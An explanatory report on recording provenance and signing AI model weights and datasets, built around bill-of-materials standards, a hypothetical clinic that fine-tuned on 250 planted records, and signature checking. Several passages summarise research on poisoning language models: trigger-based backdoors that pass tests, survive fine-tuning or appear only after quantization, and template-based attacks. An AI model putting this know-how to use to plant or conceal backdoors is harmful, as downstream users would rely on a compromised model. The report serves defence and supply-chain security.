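# Sharing provenance and compromise information about AI model weights, datasets and accelerators

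## Which parts of an AI system can be compromised, and who needs to know

Most components of an AI system come from someone other than the organisation running it. The central component is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which its developer stores in files that people can copy or alter. The developer also needs datasets to train on, software libraries to load and run the files, accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic) and the firmware that controls those chips. A component's provenance is the record of where it came from, what went into it and who changed it. A component is compromised when someone changes or copies it without authorisation.

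Software companies have long exchanged this kind of information about ordinary programs. The practice is newer for AI components, whose number has grown faster than knowledge about them. Hugging Face, a registry (a public site for downloading models and datasets), holds more than two million models, according to Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker (2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from the site and noted how little was known about the supply relationships behind such models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attackers have already exploited some of the weak points in the supply of open models, where a stranger may replace a model with malware or a developer may unknowingly train on poisoned data.

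### From collected data to a deployed product

*Sentry* (2025) defines the machine-learning supply chain as running from data collection and preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Different people hold the system's parts at each stage, and they see different problems.

The first part is the data, which somebody scrapes from the web, buys from an aggregator or pays contractors to write. A maintainer keeps the dataset and publishes new versions. The maintainer is best placed to notice a batch of strange entries, though nobody may be checking when there are millions of them. The developer who trains a model on the data holds the weights and, usually, the only reliable account of which data went in. If the developer rents its accelerators, the cloud provider holds the chip and firmware records and will normally see a hardware fault before any customer does.

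Then the developer uploads the weights to a registry, which has access to every file it hosts. Outside security firms scan the models on Hugging Face, which shows users their findings, so a scanning firm may know about a dangerous file before its publisher does. Other organisations download the model and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job). They have the new weights and their own data, but seldom the data used to train the original. Some models in commercial use have dozens of contributors, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025).

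The organisation that deploys the model and the people who use it are last in the supply chain. They are often the first to see odd behaviour but know the least about its cause, because a dataset maintainer or developer several steps earlier in the chain holds the records that could explain it. The main reason to share information is to get it to the people who notice problems but lack these records.

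*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) lists seven components of AI systems that consist of or carry data: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and the two kinds of software interface that programs use to reach them. Sherman criticizes policymakers for focusing on one component at a time, training data around 2017 and weights now.

### Four situations that call for different warnings

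People use "compromised" loosely to mean at least four things. Someone may have altered the component, for instance by poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Attackers usually poison data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Someone may have copied the component without permission. The component may have an accidental flaw, such as a bug in the library that loads weight files. Or a government or customer may distrust the supplier because of who controls it, and put it on an exclusion list without any proven fault in the product.

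| Situation | Does a legitimate user's copy misbehave? | What the warning should set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Altered component | Possibly, and perhaps only under a trigger | Users compare files and versions, stop using the affected ones and test what they built from them |
| Unauthorised copy | No, unless the intruder also changed something | The owner finds out how the copy left and closes the route; users change nothing |
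| Accidental flaw | Yes, for anyone with that version under the right conditions | Users install the fix, or avoid the faulty function until there is one |
| Distrusted supplier | Nobody has shown that it does | Users check whether the restriction applies to them and plan a replacement |

Copying matters because weights are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024) cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND also counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Guarding particular copies is pointless once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so a theft warning makes sense only for private weights.

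An intruder who could copy the weights may also have been able to change them. RAND's analysis covers only theft and leaves the integrity of the model out of scope. That is a reasonable limit for a study, but users who receive a theft notice also need to know whether anyone has checked the original weights for changes.

### Four tools from software security

Most of the machinery for such warnings comes from ordinary software. A hash is a short digest that a program computes from a file's content. Change a single bit of the file and the digest comes out different, so two people can establish over the telephone whether they hold the same file. A match proves sameness and nothing else: a poisoned file has a perfectly good hash. (A signature goes one step further and ties the digest to somebody who vouches for the file.)

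A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, its users can find the affected programs by searching their SBOMs instead of inspecting their machines. An AI bill of materials also lists model weights and datasets.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number, made up of a year and a serial number, for one publicly known flaw. A scanner vendor and a hospital can use it to confirm they mean the same flaw, but the hospital needs other information to determine whether its own installation is exposed.

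In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, and both sides allow time for a fix before the details are made public. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes an example from AI. In February 2025 the two researchers, who work for the security firm Palo Alto Networks, told Google about a weakness in the way its catalogue fetched models by name. Google started daily scans for models whose owners had disappeared, and the researchers published in September. This process depends on the supplier responding to reports, which an anonymous uploader on a registry may well not do.

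### Where software practice fits badly

Sherman finds that access controls, monitoring and encryption already address many of the risks to AI data, and he warns against treating everything about AI as new. His two exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks, both stem from the nature of model weights.

Nobody can find faults in a model by reading its weights. A programmer can find an inserted instruction by comparing two versions of a program line by line, but a weights file is just several billion numbers. Testers have to examine the model's behaviour instead, and a backdoor is designed to pass tests. In the experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model with a backdoor scored 91.55% on its ordinary task after fine-tuning, against 91.68% for a clean one, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Tests can also miss a backdoor if they are run on the wrong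 form of the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes malicious behaviour that appears only after someone compresses the weights for deployment.

Weights are also harder to patch than library code. The maintainer of a library can correct a few lines and send everyone an update, but unwanted behaviour in a model can't be pinpointed in the same way, so the developer often has to retrain the model or withdraw it. Users' own fine-tuning sometimes largely removes a backdoor, but not reliably. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter coding model still succeeded 20% of the time after a developer's harmless fine-tuning, and a version strengthened to survive succeeded 74% of the time.

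Names are also unreliable identifiers. Owners can rename a repository or transfer it to someone else, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, and Saraf and Balassiano showed that a stranger could register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model under it. A warning that identifies a model only by name can therefore miss people who have the compromised files and alarm people who don't.

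Conversion causes even more trouble. People who run models on their own machines typically download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often four) to save memory, and someone other than the developer usually made that copy. Conversion changes the file's hash even when nobody has tampered with it, and the developer's signature on the original doesn't verify the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that none of 198 popular repositories of converted models recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, achieves the equivalent for over 96% of its packages. The file format for converted models has no field for the missing information. When Liu and Tsai worked out two unrecorded settings, they reproduced seven of eight files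 from four of the repositories bit for bit, so the problem seems to be mostly missing records, at least for recent files.

Finally, a derivative model, made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or converting another model, can inherit its parent's faults. Nguyen and colleagues traced the use of a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text and had more than 655,000 downloads. A scanner had flagged it because loading the file could run arbitrary code. They found 24 models fine-tuned from it, 449 code repositories that referred to it and 82 hosted applications that used it. These figures measure exposure rather than damage, since a flagged file does harm only if someone loads it, and only some of the 24 derivatives kept the unsafe file format. But a warning on the parent's page would reach few of the people downstream. Ordinary software has dependencies too, but models add a complication,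 because an operator may combine a base model with separately supplied add-on weights at the moment of use, so that no single file contains the whole model.

### A clinic with 250 planted records

An imaginary clinic wants to sort patients' messages by urgency. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone have the weights. The model has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 14 gigabytes, which the developer has split into four files. The clinic rents 64 accelerators from a cloud provider and fine-tunes the model on 200,000 records from a public dataset. Each record is an old message with an urgency rating. Some months later, it emerges that somebody planted 250 of the records. All 250 contain the same odd phrase and are rated "not urgent", whatever the patient describes.

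One in 800 records was planted. A reviewer reading 100 records at random would have had about a 12% chance of coming across a planted one, which she would still have had to recognise. For a 95% chance of coming across one, she would have needed to read roughly 2,400.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger. This held for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which is closer to the clinic's situation. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and added poisoned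 ones meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data, and without the trigger the model behaved normally.

This gives the clinic good reason to be suspicious, but no proof. The figure of 250 comes from models trained from scratch, the clinic's dataset is twice the size of the largest in the fine-tuning tests, and rating urgency is a different task from those tested. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages a commercial model goes through.

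### What the recipient of a warning has to find out

If the dataset's maintainer now sends out a warning, the clinic first needs to find out whether its copy contains the 250 records. It could search for them if the warning included their text or a separate hash of each. The dataset's name would not be enough, because the maintainer may have published several versions under one name. A hash of the whole dataset would not match if the clinic had shuffled the records before training.

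Even if the clinic finds the records, its model may be unaffected. The clinic may have filtered some of them out, or may be running a model that it trained on an earlier version of the data. Even a model trained on all 250 may not respond to the phrase. The clinic can test for this if the warning includes the phrase, but otherwise it can establish only that the model was exposed to the records.

A good warning gives a manager something to do the same day, such as taking the model off urgent messages and having staff read them until the clinic has redone the fine-tuning from scratch on the remaining 199,750 records. It also lists what is not under suspicion. The planted records give no reason to doubt the developer's four files or the 64 accelerators, and if the warning doesn't make that clear, someone will spend a week checking them.

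The last question is whom the clinic may tell. It will want to inform its patients and anyone it gave the model to, but the maintainer may want it to stay quiet until other users have had time to act. If the warning includes no rule about sharing it, the clinic has to guess. Staying quiet leaves people relying on a model that may play down an emergency, while forwarding the notice spreads the trigger phrase to people who might type it in.

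## Recording what a model was made from

The clinic can search its training data for the 250 planted records only if it knows which data it used. The maintainer's warning arrives months after the training run, so someone has to record what goes into the model at the time of training. For ordinary programs, engineers do this with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. In 2026, two groups of government agencies set out what such a list should contain, one group for AI systems and the other for software in general.

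### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What the author of the record writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when, with which tool and in which format; its version and signature; which components contain or derive from which others |
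| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system's name, version, date and producer; its components; how data moves between them and what happens to users' data; its intended field of use |
| Models | 13 | The identity, ancestry, hash, design, training methods and licence of each model |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The identity, origin, hash, contents, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, including firmware, and a link to a hardware bill of materials if there is one |
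| Security properties | 4 | Protections in place, certifications, how to report a problem, and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The thirteen model elements start with the model's name, machine-readable identifier, version, date and producer. The author also enters a hash of the weights and the algorithm that computed it. The remaining elements cover the model's design and size, its inputs and outputs, how the developer trained it, its licence, links to further documents, and a description. The agencies ask for the description to name the model that the developer started from and any known derivatives. An author can also enter this ancestry in the metadata cluster, as a formal relationship between two components. A program can follow such relationships from one model to the next but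 can't reliably extract them from prose, so a person has to read the description if the ancestry is recorded only there.

For each dataset, the author gives a name, a licence, a hash and an identifier such as a web address, and describes the dataset's contents, purpose, statistics and sensitivity. A provenance element covers who created the dataset, where the material came from, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. Another element lists the tools used on the dataset and any earlier dataset it derives from.

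The dataset cluster has no element for a version or a date, although the model cluster has both. An author can put the version in the web address and the date under provenance, but the form has no prompt for either. The hash is therefore the only dependable way to tell which edition a developer used, but the cluster also lacks an element for the hash algorithm.

The agencies say the elements are voluntary and create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries may already require some of the same information by law. They considered adding an element for how autonomously a system acts, which would help someone judge the damage a compromise could do, but decided against it for now. They also accept that a list does little for security until its owner connects it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

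### How the AI list fits with the general one

The G7 elements supplement those for ordinary software, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a 2021 list and has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, and eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The fields also apply to AI software, but CISA adds none for AI and refers readers to the G7 list. This guidance creates no requirements either, although CISA notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

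An SBOM that followed only the general list could be done correctly and still be useless to the clinic. CISA wants an SBOM to cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies, so that a recipient who doesn't find a faulty component on the list can conclude that the fault doesn't affect them. This may be its most valuable use, since most warnings concern things that most people don't have. But CISA also lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which would exclude datasets and, on a reasonable reading, weights files. If the poisoned dataset isn't on such a list, the clinic still can't tell whether it is affected.

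The two lists also define relationships differently. In CISA's definition, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. A trained model doesn't need its training data to operate, so this definition also excludes the dataset. The G7 definition adds derivation, which covers a model fine-tuned from another.

CISA also wants exactly one organisation named as the producer of each component, whereas the G7 agencies allow several for a model, such as the company that trained it and the one that fine-tuned it. The clinic can satisfy both by listing the developer's original model and its own fine-tuned version as separate components, each with one producer. This is also better practice because a warning about the original model then applies to one entry, and a warning about the clinic's data applies to the other.

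### CycloneDX and SPDX

Neither group of agencies prescribes a file format. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and advises organisations to accept either. Both are open standards that people and programs can read, and both have AI extensions.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In CycloneDX, an author can list a dataset as a component of the type "data", with hashes and links. The list is flat, so the author can't record that one dataset is part of another, or that a developer trained a model on one and tested it on the other. CycloneDX also has a detailed scheme for recording vulnerabilities in each component, but according to the comparison, it doesn't link them to the models built with that component.

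Safronov and colleagues criticise SPDX more strongly. They write that it treats datasets as ordinary files or packages, with a name, a licence and a checksum, and has no scheme for describing a dataset's structure, role or origin. This seems too strong, or out of date, since SPDX has a dataset profile alongside its AI profile. They also object that neither format cryptographically ties a dataset to the weights trained on it, so a reader can't check whether the developer really used the listed dataset. They use the comparison to introduce their own alternative, and someone from either project might have scored the formats differently.

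For the clinic, the choice between CycloneDX and SPDX matters less than how the author fills in the file. The clinic could act on a CycloneDX list that names the dataset, gives its hash and links it to the model, but not on an SPDX list with an empty dataset profile.

### Signed and verifiable records

Safronov and colleagues propose an alternative called TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), which treats each ingredient as a signed object. A training-data object holds a dataset's hash, source address, access time and licence. One or more of these form a data pack. The data pack and the training code make up a trained system, which produces the weights. The weights, a configuration file and the code that runs the model make up the system people use. Each object refers to the ones it came from, so someone who learns that a dataset is bad can trace it by its hash to the data packs that include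 it, then to the weights, and then to the systems that run them.

Safronov and colleagues also list the detection of poisoned data among TAIBOM's uses, but the method compares hashes, so it catches only changes made after the signing. If the maintainer of the clinic's dataset had signed it with the 250 records already inside, every check would have passed. TAIBOM would still have helped the clinic afterwards by showing which of its models had used the data. The researchers point out that "trusted" in their sense doesn't mean secure, because the scheme assumes that dataset providers and signers are honest. They leave to future work how to withdraw the signatures on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned, which the maintainer would need to do. They compare features across four situations but report no trial of the system in use.

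Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) went further in building and testing in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They extended CycloneDX for secure research environments, where scientists analyse health records and other sensitive data. Their software runs inside the same container (a sealed package of a program and its libraries) as the analysis. Before the job starts, it lists the installed libraries. While the job runs, it records any other libraries and models the program loads. Afterwards, it hashes the results, looks up known vulnerabilities in everything it has listed, and signs the record.

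The researchers rebuilt software environments from such records at four isolated sites and reported 98.7% fidelity, with small deviations where a job had fetched system libraries missing from the record. In a second test, three of four sites reproduced the containers bit for bit. Across 17 workflows, 96.2% of the vulnerabilities the system reported were correct matches, and it found 91.4% of those it should have found. It missed some because they were in undeclared libraries. The time an analyst spent on each check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

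These results come from controlled tests and replays, not from independent organisations using the system in practice. The standard workflow used a cancer-prediction model made of decision trees, which is far smaller than a language model. The percentages concern software libraries and repeated runs, and none of the tests involved tracing a bad dataset to the models that had used it.

The sample record in the paper shows why that gap matters. It identifies the training data as version 5 of a cancer registry, with a catalogue number, but gives no hash of the data, although the researchers recommend dataset hashes elsewhere. The entry is also free text in a field they invented, so another organisation's software would not be set up to read it. The validation program printed in the paper would accept a record with neither a signature nor any mention of training data. Passing validation shows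 only that a file has the right structure, so the recipient still has to check that the useful fields are filled in.

### Records for datasets

A separate group is working on a standard for recording what happened to a dataset before any developer trained on it. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, wrote version 1.0.0 of its Data Provenance Standards and took them to OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards. OASIS (2025) announced the move in March 2025, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among the supporters. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the aim was a common way to label data with its origin and how it was collected, down to individual databases, tables and columns.

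Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 is still a first draft. It is dated 7 May 2026, and its public review ran until 12 June. OASIS (2026) reported in May that the committee's ballot on the draft received six votes in favour, one more than it needed. The *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) describes a scheme for tracking the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data, which the committee developed through more than 150 discussions across industries. A company that adopts the draft now may have to change its records when the committee revises it.

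The standard is meant for business data in general, and compliance is one of its main purposes. Column labels suit compliance well because a company can use them to find every column that contains patients' names. But planted examples are added as rows. The clinic's planted records fill the same two columns as the good ones, a message and a rating, so column labels wouldn't distinguish them. A maintainer who wants to be able to separate them later has to record the origin of each row, or at least of each batch of contributions.

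### Scraped data whose sources change

Data from the web is harder to record, because the source can change after the developer has copied it. Suppose a developer collects a million web pages in March. She can record each address, the date, the filters she applied, and a hash of each page as it arrived, with the hashes taking up about 32 megabytes in total. If site owners edit some of the pages in June, her record is still correct about March, but anyone who then fetches the same addresses gets different data. They can tell which pages changed by comparing hashes, but they can't recover the old text from a hash, so nobody can inspect what the model learned from unless the developer kept a copy.

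A single hash for the whole collection would be much less useful, because it would show that something had changed but not which page.

Some web datasets contain only links, and each user downloads the content themselves. Two developers can have copies of the dataset with identical hashes but train on different material because they downloaded the content in different months. The maintainer's hash covers only the list of links, so each developer has to hash the content they received and record when they downloaded it.

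The proposals cover this unevenly. TAIBOM has fields for the source address and access time. Radanliev and colleagues recommend recording the sampling method and the period for which a description of the data holds. The G7 list has room for the collection method, such as web crawling, but, as with other datasets, no element for the date. These fields help when someone later discovers that a site served planted text between two dates and developers need to know whether they visited in that period. They can't show whether a page was trustworthy when the developer copied it.

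### How complete the records are on Hugging Face

All these proposals depend on people filling in the fields. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much of this information Hugging Face models already provide. They collected the entries for 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about one in thirty. They ran a free tool on each from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The tool reads a model's page and files and writes an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format.

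The tool also gives each record a score out of 100. Fields that CycloneDX requires, metadata, and basic facts about the component are worth 20 points each. Documentation about the model (its training data, limitations and so on) is worth 30, and links to outside sources are worth 10. Each category's score is its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that are present. The tool then takes off up to 25% if important fields are missing.

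The average score was 54.31, and all records scored between 46.60 and 68.70. The range is narrow partly because of the scoring method. Every record got the full 20 points for required fields, which the tool fills in automatically, and nearly every record got 8 out of 20 for metadata. A publisher who wrote almost nothing would still have scored in the forties. Scores were much lower in the categories that depend on the publisher; on average, records had 19.51% of the documentation about the model.

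| Field | Share of the 97,940 records that have it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.76% |
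| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use; information about training | 0% |

The figure for training datasets matters most here. These records name no dataset for about six in ten models, so if a maintainer announced that a popular dataset was poisoned, a search would not show whether those models had been trained on it. For the rest, the records name a dataset, but the name may not show which version the developer used. Developers named the training data for 64.93% of models with a link to a research paper and 35.35% of those without, so academic habits probably account for some of the existing documentation.

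The bottom rows need more caution because the tool, not the publishers, wrote all the records that Erfan and colleagues studied. When a field such as intended use is empty in all 97,940 records, the most likely explanation is that the tool never fills it in, not that no publisher has ever described it. The researchers acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected which fields appear. It may also have affected the descriptions, only 211 of which had any real content. The 39.35% figure is more believable because the tool can clearly find dataset names, though it may have missed some that publishers mentioned only in running text. The sample also leaves out private models and those with few downloads, and 84% of it is text generators.

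The score is also a poor guide to whether anyone could trace a fault. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report on don't include a hash of the weights or data, or the name of a parent model. Many of the 269 records with the top score are for quantized copies, and Liu and Tsai found that the makers of such copies leave out details needed to repeat the conversion exactly. An outsider may therefore be unable to connect a file to its original even when its record has the top score.

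### Secrecy, cost, accuracy and age

A developer may consider its list of training data a trade secret, and the data may contain private information about people. CISA lets a record's authors withhold a field if they mark it as withheld rather than unknown, and asks them to give recipients a way to enquire about redacted security information. It adds that recipients may treat a record as incomplete if essential data is missing. Radanliev and colleagues argue that a record needs to link a model to its data through identifiers and hashes but doesn't need to contain the data.

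Publishing a hash of a dataset works well for a hospital that may later have to prove which confidential file it used. It works less well for a company that wants to hide which public datasets it used, because anyone with a copy of the same dataset can compute the hash and recognise it. Hashing short texts one by one also protects them poorly, because someone who suspects that a patient wrote "I have chest pain" can hash those words and look for a match. But an organisation can keep the detailed list private and search it when a warning comes. The list keeps much of its value this way, as long as the organisation does search it and tells the people who use its models what it finds.

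How much work recording takes depends mainly on when it is done. Radanliev and colleagues needed a median of 47 milliseconds to validate a record and an average of 2.3 seconds to look up its vulnerabilities. Hashes for the clinic's 200,000 records would fit into 6.4 megabytes. Very large datasets are difficult to sign in full, and Safronov and colleagues suggest signing samples instead, which gives weaker assurance. For most organisations, though, reconstructing the history of a model they trained two years ago without keeping notes takes the most work. No tool can recover information that no longer exists, so it would be reasonable to start with new models and enter "unknown" for much of the history of older ones.

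The most serious of the four objections is that developers describe their own models, and may do so wrongly or dishonestly. A signature doesn't answer this objection. CISA explains that a signature on an SBOM gives assurance about who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but that accuracy and completeness need other checks. For ordinary software, CISA suggests analysing the finished program to find components missing from the list, but there is no comparable way to identify a model's training data from its weights.

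Researchers can build systems that record what went into a model automatically, rather than relying on the developer to write it down. Erfan and colleagues describe several such systems. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training, including hashes of the datasets. Atlas and Laminator rely on protected areas of the hardware, so a developer would have to defeat the chip's security to falsify an entry. These systems can establish that a certain file went into a certain training run, but not whether the file was any good or what went into a base model that someone else trained earlier. Developers can also choose not to use them. Honest but careless developers are probably a more common problem than dishonest ones, and automatic recording helps a great deal with carelessness.

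Finally, records go out of date. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every version of the software and a revised one whenever the author finds a mistake. It concedes that online services may change so often that constant new SBOMs would overwhelm both authors and recipients, and suggests that recipients fetch snapshots automatically instead. The problem is worst for a model that a company runs on its own servers and can replace overnight under the same name. It is smaller for a downloaded file, because the list of what went into version 1.0 stays true and is wrong only if somebody applies it to version 1.1. Including a hash of the weights in the record guards against that mistake. Information about the outside world, such as known vulnerabilities, known derivatives and whom to contact, still goes out of date.

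### A record for the clinic's model

The clinic could have written the following record on the day it finished fine-tuning. Most entries correspond to G7 elements, but the hashes of individual records, the download date and the note on which services use the model go beyond them.

| Field | The clinic's entry | Needed once the dataset proves to be poisoned? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Version 1, 3 March, signed by the clinic's IT department | No |
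| Model | Message sorter 1.0, with a SHA-256 hash of the fine-tuned weights | **Yes**, to find every copy of the affected file |
| Derived from | The developer's 7-billion-weight model, exact revision, with a SHA-256 hash of each of its four files | **Yes**, to start again from the same clean weights |
| Dataset | Web address, revision 14, downloaded on 2 March | **Yes**, to compare with the revisions in the warning |
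| Dataset hash | SHA-256 of the file as downloaded, before shuffling | **Yes**, to confirm which edition the clinic had |
| Hashes of individual records | 200,000 SHA-256 hashes, in a separate file | **Yes**, to find the planted records |
| Processing | No records removed; order shuffled | **Yes**, to rule out that a filter had removed them |
| Origin of the data | Messages from several clinics; who rated their urgency is unknown | Perhaps, if the maintainer is looking for the culprit |
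| Training run | Dates, settings and software versions | **Yes**, to repeat the fine-tuning without the planted records |
| Services using the model | The queue for patients' messages | **Yes**, to know where staff must take over |
| Accelerators | 64, rented; link to the provider's hardware bill of materials | No |
| Licences | Those of the base model and the dataset | No |
| Base model's training data | Withheld by the developer | No |

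With this record, the clinic can check within minutes whether it trained on the edition in the warning. If it had noted only the dataset's name, as the better Hugging Face pages do, it would first have to find out which edition was current when it downloaded the data, and the maintainer might not have kept a list of editions. The hashes of individual records help only if the maintainer computes them the same way, including spaces and line breaks, so the clinic should write its method next to them.

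The last row is harmless in this case because the planted records were in the clinic's own fine-tuning data. If somebody had poisoned the base model's training data, the clinic could not have found out on its own. It would have depended on the developer to keep a similar record, search it, and warn everyone who had downloaded the four files.

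## Signing weights and datasets and checking them on arrival

The clinic's record includes a hash for each of the developer's four weight files, but the clinic computed those hashes itself after the download. If somebody had swapped a file on the registry the day before, the clinic would have recorded the replacement's hash. Copying the hashes from the model's page is little better, because an intruder who can replace a file can probably edit the page too. The clinic needs a statement from the developer about what the files should contain, with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The developer computes the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anybody can check it with the matching public key.

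### From a folder of files to one signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a free program for signing models in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described the format behind it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The procedure has six steps:

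1. The developer's program hashes every file in the model's folder. Besides the weights, these include the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model reads.
2. The program lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in one small separate file, which the developer uploads beside the model.
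5. The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, and whether the signer is the one the recipient expected.
6. It hashes the files that actually arrived and compares each result with the manifest.

If a developer instead signs each file separately, somebody could combine properly signed files from two different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under OASIS, also recommends one manifest for the whole model. According to its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a program can reduce the manifest to a single root hash, which other documents can use to refer to the entire model.

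The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the signed weights alone and alters the templates, the text files that wrap a user's message before the model receives it. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open registries treat templates as editable files and so rarely do this.

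Checking takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14-gigabyte model, the size of the clinic's, in 0.88 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Their largest model, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Checking the signature added about six milliseconds. The clinic's server will be slower, but even a disk that reads 500 megabytes a second would read the four files in half a minute. CoSAI recommends checking straight after the download and again just before loading the model, since somebody could change the files in between.

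### One changed byte

If somebody with access to the registry's storage changed one byte in the third of the clinic's four files, only one of the model's 7 billion two-byte weights would change, and the model would probably answer exactly as before.

The clinic's program first checks the signature on the manifest, which is valid because nobody has changed the manifest. It then hashes each file. The hashes of the first, second and fourth files match those in the manifest, but the hash of the third is completely different, so the program rejects the model.

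Red Hat ran a similar trial on a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM. The tester signed the model, deleted its configuration file and checked it again, and the program reported "Signature mismatch". That message doesn't show which file was wrong or why. An interrupted download or a failing disk produces the same result as an attack, so the clinic should compare the hashes one at a time, set the bad file aside as evidence, and download that file again. If the new copy matches, the fault was probably in the transfer. If it fails again over a different connection, the clinic should tell the developer and the registry.

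A more careful attacker would change more than the file:

| What the attacker does | What the clinic's check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte of a weight file | The file's hash differs from the manifest |
| Also corrects the hash in the manifest | The developer's signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with their own key | The signature is valid but belongs to the wrong signer |
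| Signs it with the developer's stolen key | Nothing |
| Plants records in the data before anyone signs it | Nothing |

The third row depends on the clinic knowing whose signature to expect. A program that accepts any valid signature would accept the attacker's.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OpenSSF's format lets the publisher choose the key. Red Hat lists four options, which differ in what a recipient can learn about the signer.

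| Method | What the recipient needs first | What the signature reveals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key, kept for years | The public key, from a trustworthy place | That somebody with the private key signed | A thief can sign anything, and nobody else need see it |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate, from a trustworthy place | A name that nobody has checked | The same theft, or an impostor using the name |
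| Certificate from an authority | The authority's own certificate | A name that the authority has checked | Theft, or an authority that certifies the wrong person |
| Sigstore | The signer's account name and login provider | The account and the time, in a public log | Somebody takes over the account, or nobody reads the log |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from the company's NGC catalogue. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three with a matching set. A first-time user would not notice the change, but someone who had kept the certificate from an earlier visit would. It is therefore safest to get the certificate once, by a separate route if possible, and keep it.

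Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software that removes the need to guard a key. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and their program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account and expires after about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and sends a record of the signature to a public log. The private key is then no longer needed. Users can still check the signature years later because the log entry shows that it was made while the certificate was valid.

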